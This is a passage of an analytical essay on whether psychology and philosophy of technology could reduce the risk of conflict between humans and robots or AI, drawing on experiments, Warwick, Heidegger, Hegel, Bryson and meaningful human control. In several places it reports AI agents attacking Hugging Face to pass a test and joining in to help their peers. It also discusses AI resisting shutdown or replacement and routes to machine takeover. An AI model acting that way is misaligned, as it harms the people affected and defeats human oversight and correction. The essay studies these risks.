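However, the humanoids now at work in factories and theme parks look mechanical, and hardly anyone could mistake a Unitree G1 for a person. According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people find nearly human things eerier than either clearly mechanical or more fully human ones. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) found this pattern among three robots. A two-footed robot seemed eerier than both a spider-like robot and a more human-like one from Unitree. A manufacturer could therefore make a humanoid less unsettling by making it either more or less human.

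### A robot with a mind

People also react to the mental abilities they think a robot has. In two online experiments with 335 and 536 participants, Grundke found that robots able to read human minds made people uneasy. Robots that could only read emotions, as people do every day, caused less aversion. Grundke then ran two more experiments, with 559 and 396 participants, and predicted that a robot's mental abilities would cause aversion to it. They did not, and people instead disliked the robot because it seemed incompetent.

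In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), researchers used videos to convince some participants that robots could have conscious minds. These participants saw robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness than other participants did, but they also expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff and were more likely to choose a pro-robot organisation for a donation. Their fears for human safety and jobs were about the same as other participants'. Greater identity threat therefore doesn't always make people more hostile, and reducing this threat alone might accomplish little.

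People may also adjust their idea of what makes them special. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues found that people who saw robots as having agency, the capacity to plan and act, considered agency less important to being human. If this happens generally, identity threat could fade as people get used to what machines can do, but people would still fear losing their jobs for as long as those jobs were at risk. Participants in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) generally viewed robots favourably, but worried most about job losses and excessive dependence on robots.

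Much of this research records what people in one country think of a picture or video, so it isn't clear how far the findings apply elsewhere. The World Economic Forum's *Human-robot interaction is coming. Are we ready for it?* claims that acceptance of robots varies widely between cultures, but Gray and colleagues found only mixed evidence of meaningful cultural differences in the fear of replacement.

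### Whether robots bring people together

If robots seem like an outside group, people might feel closer to one another. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested this idea in six studies with more than 3,000 participants.

In one study, 323 people read either an article about robots taking more and more human jobs or an article that called robot workers a fad. Those who read the first article reported slightly less anxiety about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations, and objected to fewer of these groups as neighbours. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations, which means a random reader of the first article would be less prejudiced than a random reader of the second about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the articles made no difference.

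In another study, 729 people acted as treasurer of an imaginary future community and divided bonuses averaging $100 per worker. On average, Black workers received $4.67 less than white workers when all the workers were human, and $1.29 less when some were robots. The gap between Asian and white workers also narrowed, but that change could easily have been due to chance.

In a third study, 599 people rated how acceptable they would find members of various groups as a doctor, a politician or a child's spouse. Participants who also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for these roles rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. Jackson and colleagues attribute such results to a stronger sense of common humanity. This result could also be a simple contrast effect, in which people seem more acceptable when compared with a robot.

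The effect didn't appear in every study. In the fifth, 583 people each wrote a short essay about robot workers, an anxious moment or their breakfast. Those who wrote about robots identified with more human groups, but overall they were no less prejudiced. Jackson and colleagues suspect that an unfamiliar sorting task distracted the participants. The effect appeared again in the sixth study, and it averaged about 0.26 standard deviations across all six.

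Jackson and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found the opposite effect outside the laboratory. Over 42 years, prejudice rose more in the countries that automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose. They suggest that people who don't realise they lost their jobs to automation may blame immigrants instead. The country data are probably a better guide to the long-term effect, because unemployment can last for years and an article about robots takes only minutes to read.

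No independent team seems to have published a replication. When Gray and colleagues later reviewed the possibility that robots would unite people, the only experimental work they cited for it was this research, which Gray had co-written. Noah Castelo, another of the researchers, said in Vice's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism* that robots "certainly aren't going to get rid of racism altogether".

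Even if the effect is real, greater human solidarity would not necessarily make a war with machines less likely. It might help governments cooperate after an attack, and the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise badly wanted that cooperation. But it might also help a leader gain support by turning the public against the machines.

### Affection and attacks

People can easily become fond of machines. HitchBOT, a robot that could not walk, travelled by relying on strangers to carry it, until somebody destroyed it in Philadelphia in 2015. MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* describes an outpouring of grief over its destruction. It also reports that many viewers were horrified when the robotics company Boston Dynamics showed employees kicking a dog-like robot to demonstrate its balance. Soldiers have repaired bomb-disposal robots and looked after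 them like pets, although these machines look nothing like people and don't act on their own.

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* measured this protective reaction in about 200 people by recording their facial expressions. They showed the most anger over the abuse of the two-footed robot, which they also found the eeriest. People can therefore be unsettled by a robot and still object when somebody abuses it. The effect was modest, with the choice of robot explaining only about 4% of the variation in anger.

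People have also kicked and tipped over delivery robots, and crowds have burned driverless taxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles. These attacks attract attention, but we can't tell how common they are without a record of how many trips pass peacefully. The motives are hard to tell apart. Someone who tips over a delivery robot may hate robots, or may be drunk, trying to get the food inside, or angry with the company that owns it.

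How people react to a humanoid robot probably depends a great deal on who owns it. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) reports that communities in several American cities have reacted badly to police robots. It suggests that people may feel better about delivery robots, but notes that researchers still have to test this. People on the same street might react very differently to the same humanoid depending on whether it was delivering parcels or patrolling for the police.

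### From fear to fighting

Fear of robots could in theory lead to war, though the evidence gets weaker with each step along the way. People who felt threatened would become hostile, then attack robots or demand harsh restrictions on them. The robots or their owners would respond, and both sides would escalate.

Experiments, including one by Złotowski and colleagues, have tested whether people who feel threatened by robots become hostile to them. But these experiments measured opinions, and a person who opposes robotics research in a questionnaire may never harm a robot.

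The evidence that hostility leads to action is mostly historical. During the industrial revolution, the Luddites smashed and burned the machines that were replacing them. More recently, French supermarket workers protested against automation by blocking doors and tipping over shopping carts. Gray and colleagues cite both cases, but the workers' quarrel in each was with employers. People under the same pressure may respond differently. In a survey across 16 countries, workers who were more afraid of automation were more likely to plan further training. Other studies link automation to hostility towards immigrants and to employees undermining their colleagues, so fear of machines can cause conflict between people even if nobody attacks a machine.

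Harsh restrictions don't require public hostility either. The American ban on importing new humanoid models, for example, was partly industrial policy.

There is no direct evidence that robots would retaliate. When someone kicks a G1, it moves to keep its balance and has no desire to retaliate. Its owner might respond with cameras, guards or a lawsuit, though the law might not always favor the owner. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* considers cases in which a person who feels threatened by a robot could justifiably use force against it.

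In theory, a more capable AI might have a reason to respond to a human attack. But in Salib and Goldstein's model, that attack can be a company's ordinary decision to replace one system with a better one. Nobody has to fear or hate the AI to make that decision, so making people less afraid would not change the AI's reason to resist.

No evidence supports the last step, escalation into mass violence. It would require many capable robots and a human or AI to direct them. Capek's play has a more believable version, in which people arm robots against the workers who smash them. If a company or government did this today, it would start a conflict between humans, with robots as the weapons.

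### Machines that apologise

Richard Pak, a psychologist at Clemson University, believes designers should think of autonomous machines less as tools and more as partners. De Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018), in *From 'automation' to 'autonomy'*, argue that such machines should be able to repair trust after a mistake. In Clemson University's *Avoid ‘Terminator’-style doomsday by treating machines more like humans, researcher says*, Pak uses fictional disasters to explain why this matters. He and Ewart de Visser place machines on a chart of autonomy against "humanness". Skynet, from *The Terminator*, has high autonomy but little ability to communicate with people, while the companions in films such as *Her* are very human-like but have little autonomy. Pak recommends designing machines that fall between the two.

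Pak gives the example of a blood glucose meter. Some older people trust the meter too much and others too little, and either mistake can harm them. He wants the device to detect and report its own errors, apologise and show empathy, so that patients don't abandon it after one failure.

This is a sensible aim for a glucose meter, as long as the result is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the machine is. The evidence that apologies produce calibrated trust is weak. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023), a later paper from Pak's field, cites a review by Esterwood and Robert that found no consistent pattern in the effects of trust repair. Esterwood and Robert also ran an experiment in which robots made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained or promised to improve. None of these responses fully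 restored trust after three mistakes, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). *When Robots Say No* (2025) cautions that the mistakes may have followed each other too quickly for trust to recover.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts to repair trust. It also cites experiments in which robots did better by apologising and accepting the blame than by denying it. But *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation was for the robot to blame outside causes. Differences in the tasks and failures may explain the two findings. If excuses do work best in some settings, a company that wanted to keep its customers would have a reason to build robots that make them, whatever caused the error.

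Fixing a fault will usually do more for justified trust than improving the way the robot apologizes. A meta-analysis of 69 studies with 7,769 participants found that a robot's performance predicted trust better than anything else. A person's general tendency to trust correlated with trust in the robot at only 0.22, accounting for about 5% of the variation.

The Skynet example shows that the proposal has little to do with preventing war. If Skynet explained its decisions kindly and apologised for mistakes, people might leave it in control of weapons for longer. A hijacked robot could also apologise convincingly and continue its attack, since the attacker would control its speech as well as its movements. Trust repair helps when people still fear a machine that works properly again, but it makes matters worse if the machine is still dangerous.

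### Human likeness and prediction

Another argument for human-like machines is that people would find them easier to predict. This might work because, as Gray and colleagues explain, treating something as an agent with desires and intentions lets people guess what it will do next. Researchers who watched chimpanzees at the Yerkes sanctuary could easily understand their behaviour by saying that one animal was angry with another or wanted to groom it. Without such terms, they had only a list of movements that made no sense. A humanoid that looked towards an object before reaching for it would similarly help the person beside it predict the reach, which might prevent an accident.

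Goldstein's recommendation to make AI more like people depends on a similar idea but applies to the whole system, not just its appearance. A human face on a machine with very different goals would encourage people to make confident but wrong predictions. They might assume, for example, that a robot would hesitate before hurting a child, because nearly everyone they have met would. To prevent a war, people and AI would also have to be able to predict each other. An AI trained on a lot of human writing may already understand people well, while people understand very little about the AI. A more human-like robot would not correct this imbalance and might hide it.

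In the Goethe-Institut interview *Evolution doesn’t care whether we’re happy*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger says human-like design can lead to "social hallucinations", in which people imagine a conscious mind in front of them when there is none. He thinks evolution favoured this because an animal could survive imagining a predator ten times but not overlooking a real one once. Companies can take advantage of this tendency. A robot that reads a customer's face and smiles at the right moment may sell a hotel upgrade, while its friendliness hides that it serves its programmers' interests first.

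The World Economic Forum raises a similar concern that robots designed to win empathy may achieve their goals more easily if they look pleasant. This is useful when a robot has to persuade a patient to take medicine, but it could be dangerous if a robot were trying to get a guard to open a door. *AI Automatons* (2025), which examines AI systems that imitate people, notes that scholars have long criticised machines that are "designed to make people feel understood" but understand nothing.

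Mass-produced robots can look identical, so someone who has lived with one for a year and learned to trust it may trust the others too. An attacker could use an identical model to get into the house, or take over the familiar robot without changing its face or voice. People usually become suspicious when a friend behaves strangely, but they might assume that a software update caused a robot's odd behaviour.

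Some critics would therefore ban robots that people cannot immediately tell from humans. Such a ban would prevent some fraud and cost industry little, because a warehouse robot doesn't need a realistic face. But it would not reduce the number of mechanical-looking humanoids that could be hijacked or used in a war. It also would not stop people from growing attached to them, since soldiers have become fond of bomb-disposal robots that have no face.

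Metzinger called the idea that robots were about to build factories on their own and lock people up in reservations "utterly absurd". He fears a military accident in which two sides' automatic weapons react to each other faster than officers can intervene, like the trading programs behind the 2010 stock-market "flash crash". Improving how people and robots treat each other would not help prevent that. He also wants researchers to avoid building machines with a conscious sense of self, because switching one off could be murder. Avoiding them would prevent a moral disaster, but an AI without feelings could still have goals and the power to pursue them.

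### Animals as a better model

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, recommends comparing robots with animals instead of people. In Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, she points out that people used oxen to plough, pigeons to carry messages and dolphins to find mines because these animals could do things people couldn't. The animals changed farming and transport without replacing people one for one. She thinks the comparison with humans encourages people in Western countries to imagine robots taking their jobs or rising up against them. It also leads to disappointment, since a robot that looks human can seldom do what a human can.

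Comparing robots with animals gives designers a good reason to choose the body that suits the task. It could also help people assign responsibility when a robot injures somebody, since they could ask what its owner did, as they do when a dog bites. But the comparison is weakest for the machines that pose the greatest danger of war, because animals can't copy themselves into other bodies or plan how to keep people from switching them off. The AI agents that organised the attack on Hugging Face within days already fit the comparison poorly. Darling told Freethink that artificial superintelligence was nowhere near, and her analogy works best while that remains true.

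She doesn't expect people to stop treating robots as living things. People name their robot vacuum cleaners and feel sorry for them when they get stuck. When she showed a robotic baby seal to colleagues who build social robots, they found it adorable, although they knew exactly how designers produce that effect. She advises people to be aware of the tendency and steer it.

Darling also asks whether people who kick robots might become crueller to animals and other people, or might get rid of aggression harmlessly. She says she doesn't know, and according to MIT Media Lab some versions of the question are extremely hard to study. Metzinger leans towards the first possibility and thinks disrespect for humanoids could encourage antisocial behaviour in general. Live Science's *Why the rise of humanoid robots could make us less comfortable*, an opinion article by Berry Billingsley of Swansea University,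 warns instead that people who always have an obliging robot at home may lose some of the tolerance they need to live with each other. Neither effect would lead directly to war, and there is little evidence for either yet.

### Keeping human aggression out of machines

Language models learn from text that people have written, and much of it is about revenge, conquest and war. Developers might therefore use knowledge of human aggression to decide what to remove from the training data, or which habits to correct after training. Pak comes close to this idea when he says designers must "use what we know about humans in the design of machines", but he is talking about trust and teamwork.

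The idea is reasonable but limited. A model that had learned to answer insults with threats would be a bad choice for controlling a robot, and psychologists could help design tests that provoke such behaviour. Removing violence from the training data is a cruder solution, because the resulting model might not recognise an assault or detect why an order was dangerous. It would be better for the model to be able to identify aggression without acting on it.

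The main weakness is that an AI can be dangerous without being aggressive. An AI with a task to finish has an incentive to avoid being switched off, even if every angry sentence is removed from its training data.

Some of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face joined in to help their peers. Most people would want a machine to be helpful towards its colleagues. This motive would be less surprising to people who study human violence, because soldiers often fight more out of loyalty to their comrades than hatred of the enemy. Psychology might therefore be more useful if developers considered loyalty, obedience and group pressure as well as aggression.

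Findings about people may not apply to language models. *AI Automatons* reports the criticism that when these models imitate social groups, they misrepresent them and portray their members as all alike. Because a model's imitation can differ from how people actually behave, developers would have to test the machine itself for loyalty or aggression.

### Which versions psychology could affect

Psychology can do little to prevent a hijacking, because an attacker can exploit a flaw such as a fixed encryption key however people feel about the robot. Psychologists could help with the recovery. If robots did most repairs and owners were afraid to switch them back on, a clear and honest signal that a particular robot was safe would help restore power sooner. The signal would have to come from an independent check, because owners could not rely on a robot's own assurance that it was safe.

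Psychology might make people slower to give a misaligned AI control over weapons, factories or the company that builds its successors, though it can't correct the AI's goals. Research on misplaced trust is useful for encouraging this caution, especially if the AI is charming. A campaign to make everyone more comfortable with machines could reduce it.

Public attitudes matter when people command the robots. In December 2022, after a public outcry, San Francisco's supervisors withdrew the permission they had given a week earlier for police robots to use deadly force. Unease about robots was useful there, and a public that had learned to like police robots might not have protested. Public feeling matters much less once a ruler has enough obedient robots, so psychological measures would have to take effect before the government bought them.

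Psychology could lower the risk most if robots or AI systems ever became a party with interests of their own, because human fear, overconfidence and the search for scapegoats could then prevent a settlement. In the earlier example of a president who gained 0.15 by rallying voters against the machines, a deal would become possible if the public were less hostile and his gain fell below 0.1. The drop in hostility would not have to be large, but it would have to extend across a whole electorate and last. The effects found in laboratories are small, and most come from showing people a single article or video.

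Less hostility would help only with the human side of the bargain. It would not make the machines' promises more credible or stop an AI from demanding more as it gained power. This version is the most speculative of the four, and psychologists can't yet study how people would treat machines that had something to lose.

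## Whether philosophical analysis of technology could lower the risk

Philosophers, unlike psychologists, can study machines that nobody has built yet. The argument for involving them is that people drift into conflict with their machines because they misunderstand what technology is. Engineers copy the human body because they think of a robot as an artificial person, and governments join arms races because they think the course of technology is fixed. If both beliefs are mistaken, clearer concepts would change what people build, and not building a dangerous machine lowers the risk more than any later safeguard can.

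In *Let Robots Be Robots*, a talk written in 2019, Jeffrey Schnapp blames the image of the robot as a human double for "bad robots, robots that fail". He notes that industrial robots easily grip hundreds of objects a minute, but when a humanoid in Darmstadt shook hands with 15 blindfolded people, four immediately noticed that it wasn't human. The other 11 did not, so the robot did better than he suggests. He would prefer "social appliances", machines with a narrow job that extend what people can do. If engineers agreed, there would be fewer humanoids to hijack or to occupy a city with. But buyers also want the human shape for stairs, doors and tools, and a better concept of the robot would not remove that demand. Makers have shipped tens of thousands of humanoids since his talk.

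Believing that a technological development is inevitable can help bring it about. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to build a robot army, and their situation is like Goldstein's stag hunt, in which each does best by matching the other's choice. A government that believes the race is inevitable will build, and its rival will have good reason to follow. An argument that changed what both expected could prevent the race. But if each government gained more by building alone than by both holding back, it would do better to build whatever it expected the other to do. Changing their expectations would not be enough, and they would need an enforceable treaty.

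### Warwick's case that machines will rule

Kevin Warwick argued in *March of the Machines* (1997), a book unrelated to Time's report of the same title on the Phantom, that machines will inevitably dominate people. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997) summarised the argument for a newspaper. Warwick reasoned that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines will become more intelligent than people. He argued that a network of intelligent machines that could not affect the physical world would be limited to running banks and trade, but that armed forces would give it weapons.

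He imagined a defence system that answered an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft without waiting for a person. An intelligent version might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy had a similar system. The side with the more intelligent system would win, and people would be pawns. Nobody could safely switch off their country's system, because that would leave the country exposed. He expected people to end up in "a life of slavery".

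Warwick had been more cautious two years earlier. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reported that he told a scientific meeting a takeover was possible and it would be crazy to rule it out. Even in the book, he was less fatalistic than his thesis. According to the publisher's description, he wanted an urgent anti-proliferation treaty, which makes sense only if people can still change the outcome.

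The weakest step in Warwick's argument is the one from intelligence to power. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the book's revised edition, points out that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate. This makes it true by definition that more intelligent machines will dominate, so the claim gives no information about any real machine. Andrew also thought Warwick was wrong to compare machines with unaided human brains, because a group of rebellious machines would face people who had loyal machines on their side. This is a good reply, but the loyal machines may be copies of the rebellious ones, like the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

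The arms-race step has held up better. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told BBC Science Focus that armed forces will feel compelled to give AI more and more decisions, because a side that holds back while its enemy does not will be at a disadvantage. He mentioned Chinese scholars who foresee a point when machines make decisions faster than people can follow. Jamming in Ukraine has already led engineers to build drones that can strike without a pilot. But competition does not always prevent limits on weapons. In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies had widely adopted them.

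Whether his point about the off switch holds depends on what the machine does. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped because their runs ended, and their stopping made no country less safe. Switching off robots that guarded a border or did most of the repairs on a power network would be much harder.

### A takeover needs a motive

In *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, Whitby and Oliver (2000) answer Warwick and de Garis by accepting that robots could come to rule people but denying that this is inevitable or even probable. They use "robot" to mean any artificial agent that can act by itself, whether or not it has a body.

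Perri 6, a British social scientist, argued that machines would need vast knowledge of the world, good judgement and the ability to act together before they could take power. He thought that to acquire all this they would have to become "machine persons" and take part in society, so any power they gained would resemble the power that people gain legitimately. Whitby and Oliver defend the possibility of a takeover, replying that such knowledge would be expensive but not impossible to get, and that purely rational machines might learn to cooperate.

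The evidence since then mostly supports Whitby and Oliver's reply. Language models acquired much of their knowledge easily, and OpenAI's agents cooperated in July 2026 without belonging to any society. Perri 6 may have been partly right about where this ability comes from, since the agents had learned from human culture, but he was wrong that only full members of society could use it.

Whitby and Oliver counter Warwick by pointing out that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies. They think motive is what writers on robot takeovers neglect most. A machine would need some reason to make the great effort of winning power. People who assume that a capable machine would want to dominate may be projecting their own motives onto it. Whitby and Oliver see "no reason at all" to think that such a motive would arise automatically. Harvey's (2024) survey of AI's history similarly describes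 the systems people have developed as tools with no motivations of their own.

Whitby and Oliver were right that nobody has to fear a machine spontaneously developing a lust for power. Their argument is less reassuring about machines with ordinary tasks, because control over people could be useful for many goals, as the argument from instrumental convergence holds. A machine can also do harm without any such desire. NDU Press (2015) pointed out that the harmful technologies it examined affected people through simple goals that humans had assigned, without hostile intent or emotion. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, with no known wish to dominate anyone.

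They also set aside the possibility of malicious people programming robots to dominate others, because they consider human malevolence a separate and familiar problem. That is reasonable in a reply to Warwick, but it leaves out hijacked fleets and robot armies, which would be dangerous even if the robots had no motives of their own.

Whitby and Oliver's advice resembles crime prevention, which tries to remove the motive, means and opportunity. They want failsafe mechanisms, machines that check one another, ethical programming and, above all, people who make the final decisions. They also warn against letting intelligent devices spread everywhere. When someone objected that homes are already full of electric motors and no takeover has followed, they answered that a motor is different from a device that runs software and communicates with others. The gradual widening of what such devices do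 could become a "functional gallop". Shark's vacuums and Unitree's humanoids fit this description well.

Whitby and Oliver end with three rules. People should not connect machines to the world without good reason and confidence, should not let the outcome depend on one type of intelligence, and should not give machines a need or desire to compete with humans. Companies now routinely break the first rule by connecting AI agents to the internet and robots to cloud services. The second rule still gives people some protection, because repairing a power station takes manual work and experience as well as planning. The third rule is hard to follow, because developers train agents to pursue goals persistently and cannot be sure which goals the agents have learned.

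Whitby and Oliver also warned that unreasonable fear could stop useful research. They compared this to a smothered mate in chess, where a player's own pieces leave the king no escape. They expected people to choose sensibly, partly because they trusted those in power. Andrew was less confident, noting that people can persist in a disastrous course while they are nominally in control.

The two sides differ most over how independent people's mistakes would be. Whitby and Oliver think people would have to make a fairly large number of clear mistakes before robots could rule them. Suppose there are five, each with a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that people make all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Now suppose an arms race has a 25% chance of happening, and each mistake has a 90% chance during a race and a 10% chance otherwise. Each mistake still has a 30% chance overall, but the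 chance of all five rises to about 15%, roughly 60 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show why competition matters so much to Warwick's argument, since it could cause many bad decisions at once. Political choices would still decide the outcome, as Whitby and Oliver say, but the most important one might be whether to race.

### Technology's hold over its makers

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger doubted that people could control technology just by deciding to use it well. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but he thinks this definition is shallow because modern technology is also a way of seeing the world. The mechanised food industry treats a field that a peasant once tended as a source of output. A power plant on the Rhine makes the river a supplier of water pressure. An airliner on a runway is less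 a thing in its own right than transport ready for use.

Heidegger calls things seen this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock always on call. He calls this way of seeing *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". People do not choose it individually. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, but the demand for paper now governs his work whether he knows it or not. Heidegger thinks the greatest danger is that people will come to see themselves as stock too, as they already do when they talk of "human resources".

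He rejects both Warwick's fatalism and the hope of mastering technology. He says that enframing is not a fate that compels anyone, and that someone who recognises it can relate to technology more freely. But in *The Turning*, Heidegger (1962) denies that people can overcome the essence of technology by their own efforts.

Heidegger's analysis fits the people who order humanoids better than it fits the robots themselves. The shareholders and governments in Capek's play saw workers and soldiers as quantities to increase, and they built robots to provide more of both. A ruler who saw a city's residents this way might find it natural to guard them with machines. However, Heidegger says that the threat does not come "in the first instance" from potentially lethal machines. He was not trying to prevent a war with them, and an engineer who agreed with him would still not know what to change in a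 robot's design.

His former student Günther Anders, who fled Germany in 1933 and later campaigned against nuclear arms, was more concerned with weapons. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) explains Anders's central idea, the "Promethean gap", as the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. For example, people can build a hydrogen bomb, but they cannot picture what it would do or mourn hundreds of thousands of dead. Anders also described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel about their limited bodies when they compare themselves with machines.

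The Promethean gap applies closely to robot soldiers, because a ruler can send them to clear a city without anyone on his side having to see what they do. Anders came closer than Heidegger to a practical rule, because he wanted people to judge the products themselves and reject some altogether. By that standard, people should not make a robot that could carry out a massacre unseen, however responsible its first buyer is.

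Dawsey, who writes from a socialist viewpoint, objects that Anders blames mechanisation and a general human failure while neglecting competition for profit. If everyone shares this failure, it is hard to say who should correct it. Foundation's managers also face commercial pressure, because they need customers whether or not they can imagine a battlefield full of Phantoms.

In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) applies these ideas to researchers who study threats to humanity's survival. He argues that they treat the future as a technological optimisation problem and judge possible futures by what technology could achieve. If he is right, some of the people trying to prevent a catastrophe share the assumptions that worried Heidegger and Anders. They could still be right about the dangers but might overlook the option of not building a machine.

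### Masters who depend on their servants

G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) describes two people who each want the other to recognise them as free. They fight until one gives in to save his life and becomes the other's servant. The master is disappointed because his only recognition comes from someone he considers beneath him, and he comes to depend on the servant's work. The servant gains skill by working on things and begins to see his own independence in what he has made.

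In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), Mark Coeckelbergh thinks the greater problem with automation is that people will remain the masters of robots, rather than become their slaves as many fear. Someone whose robots do all the work depends on them, loses touch with the things the robots handle and starts to live by their routines. He discusses the same worries about robots that care for people in a podcast, *Episode 21 Mark Coeckelbergh on Robots* (2017). He also questions whether people should describe machines in the language of masters and slaves, but he thinks this language usefully draws attention to problems between people, such as unequal power and the unemployment that automation causes.

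His argument explains how people could lose power to machines without a revolt. Butler's imaginary author had made a similar point when he said that humanity would die within six weeks of losing its machines. Dependence would also make a hijacking worse and weaken people's position if they had to bargain with an AI that controlled their robots. A fairly clear remedy is to keep enough people who can do the essential work by hand. Hegel's philosophy may help explain the danger, but it isn't needed to find it, since RAND's researchers warned about the loss of repair workers without using it.

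The comparison with a servant fails for current robots because a robot like the G1 does not fear death, want recognition or discover its independence through work. Soldiers still sometimes treat robots as comrades. Nolen Gertz, a philosopher at the University of Twente, notes that they name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. He takes this to illustrate Hegel's view that people recognise themselves by recognising others, and wants designers to take it into account. Juchniewicz (2024) suggests that recognition of technology can be one-sided, with people giving a machine "adequate regard" without expecting any in return. One-sided recognition would suit a robot that has no feelings, but a commander would still want soldiers to leave the robot behind under fire.

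### Property or an open question

Philosophers also disagree about whether robots could ever deserve moral consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* separates questions about AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people use, from questions about them as subjects. In a 2010 essay with the deliberately harsh title "Robots Should Be Slaves", the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots should remain objects that people build, sell and treat as property.

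Bryson argues that a society chooses, rather than discovers, the moral status of the things it makes, and that it should choose not to create machines with moral claims. She concludes that people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". For example, nobody has a reason to risk a life for a robot that its owner can back up and replace. The robot's owner and manufacturer also stay responsible for what it does.

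Bryson had earlier traced the fear of robot conquest to confusion about ethics. *Just Another Artifact*, which she wrote with Kime, begins with a 1995 workshop where scientists and journalists discussed how machines that made every critical decision would inevitably find humanity not worth supporting. Their later version, *Just an Artifact*, argues that AI's dangers are the same in kind as those of factories, advertising, weapons and political systems. This is a useful correction when people worry about a robot's hidden feelings and ignore its owner. It is less convincing for AI agents that, unlike factories and advertisements, can make their own plans.

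David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, wants to keep the question of robot rights open. In *Robot Rights* (2018), he separates whether robots can have rights from whether they should. He also criticises the usual method of deciding by inner properties such as consciousness, because people cannot check another being's consciousness directly and in practice respond to other beings before knowing their inner properties. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describe the wider disagreement between philosophers who look for morally relevant properties in a robot and those who look at how people relate to it. Gunkel and Bryson brought the dispute to a symposium and edited its proceedings with Steve Torrance.

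Each position could reduce one danger and increase another. If developers could reliably follow Bryson's rule, no robot would have interests to defend, so people and robots could not come into conflict as separate parties. But a developer might create an AI with lasting goals by accident. The law would then treat it as property, which Salib and Goldstein think gives a misaligned AI reason to resist. Leaving the question open, as Gunkel does, would allow for a settlement with such an AI. But companies and attackers could exploit that openness by designing a robot to plead for its life. If the law protected robots that people had grown attached to, the police might hesitate to switch off a hijacked one.

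The two views conflict less in practice than in theory. A government could treat every robot now on sale as property, keep the right to shut it down, and review their status if the evidence changed. It could not, however, follow Bryson and also allow companies to build AI systems that might have interests.

### A phrase that reached the negotiators

Meaningful human control is the best test of whether a philosophical concept can affect policy on robots. It requires that a machine's actions respond to human reasons and be traceable to a responsible person. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed the phrase in 2013, and delegates in Geneva were discussing it by 2014. The philosophical analysis came later, in 2018, when Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an account of what the phrase should mean, based on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and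 Mark Ravizza.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that make those reasons apply. Suppose a commander orders a humanoid to stop enemy soldiers from crossing a bridge, and a family runs across. The commander would want it to hold fire, and the robot meets the condition only if it does so for that reason. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for its effects. If the programmer doesn't know where the robot will fight and the commander doesn't know how it chooses targets, nobody meets this condition.

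These conditions improve on the idea of a human in the loop. An operator who has two seconds to approve a target on a blurred screen is in the loop but may have little control. A robot that reliably held fire when its commander would want it to could satisfy the tracking condition without asking about every shot. That would worry people who want a person to approve every attack, and it depends on reliability that no humanoid has shown. The conditions also help describe failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not responding to anyone's reasons for running the test, so they failed the tracking condition even though OpenAI owned every computer they ran on.

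The phrase was useful in diplomacy partly because it was vague. Governments could agree that people should keep control without agreeing on which weapons to ban. Thirteen years after the phrase appeared, the UN talks have produced plans for an instrument but no treaty, and the United States has kept its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The concept has clearly changed what diplomats argue about, but nobody has shown that it made any government give up a weapon.

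It would also do little about a ruler who used robots against his own people. If he understood the robots and personally ordered them to clear a square, investigators could easily trace the deaths to him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the robots to follow *moral* reasons, which would exclude a massacre, but someone other than the ruler would have to decide what counts as a massacre. Courts and parliaments can do that only while they can still restrain him.

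### Whether concepts arrive in time

Philosophical analysis is slow. Five years passed between the phrase "meaningful human control" and the two conditions for it, while production of humanoids has recently doubled about every six months. Even analysis that comes early enough may not be acted on. Whitby and Oliver warned about networked devices 25 years before researchers published the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots. They did not predict that particular flaw, but anyone who had followed their advice would have asked why a humanoid needed so many connections. Robot makers either did not read the analysis or had commercial reasons to connect their machines anyway.

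Competitors may accept an argument against building armed humanoids and still build them, because a company that refused might lose the contract to one that agreed. Philosophers can reply that laws and technical standards also start as arguments, and that once a standard is compulsory, a careful company no longer loses business by following it. This works more easily within one country than between rival countries. It might work between rivals if each would prefer not to build armed humanoids as long as the other doesn't, as in the stag hunt. If each gains by building them regardless of what the other does, they also need inspections and penalties.

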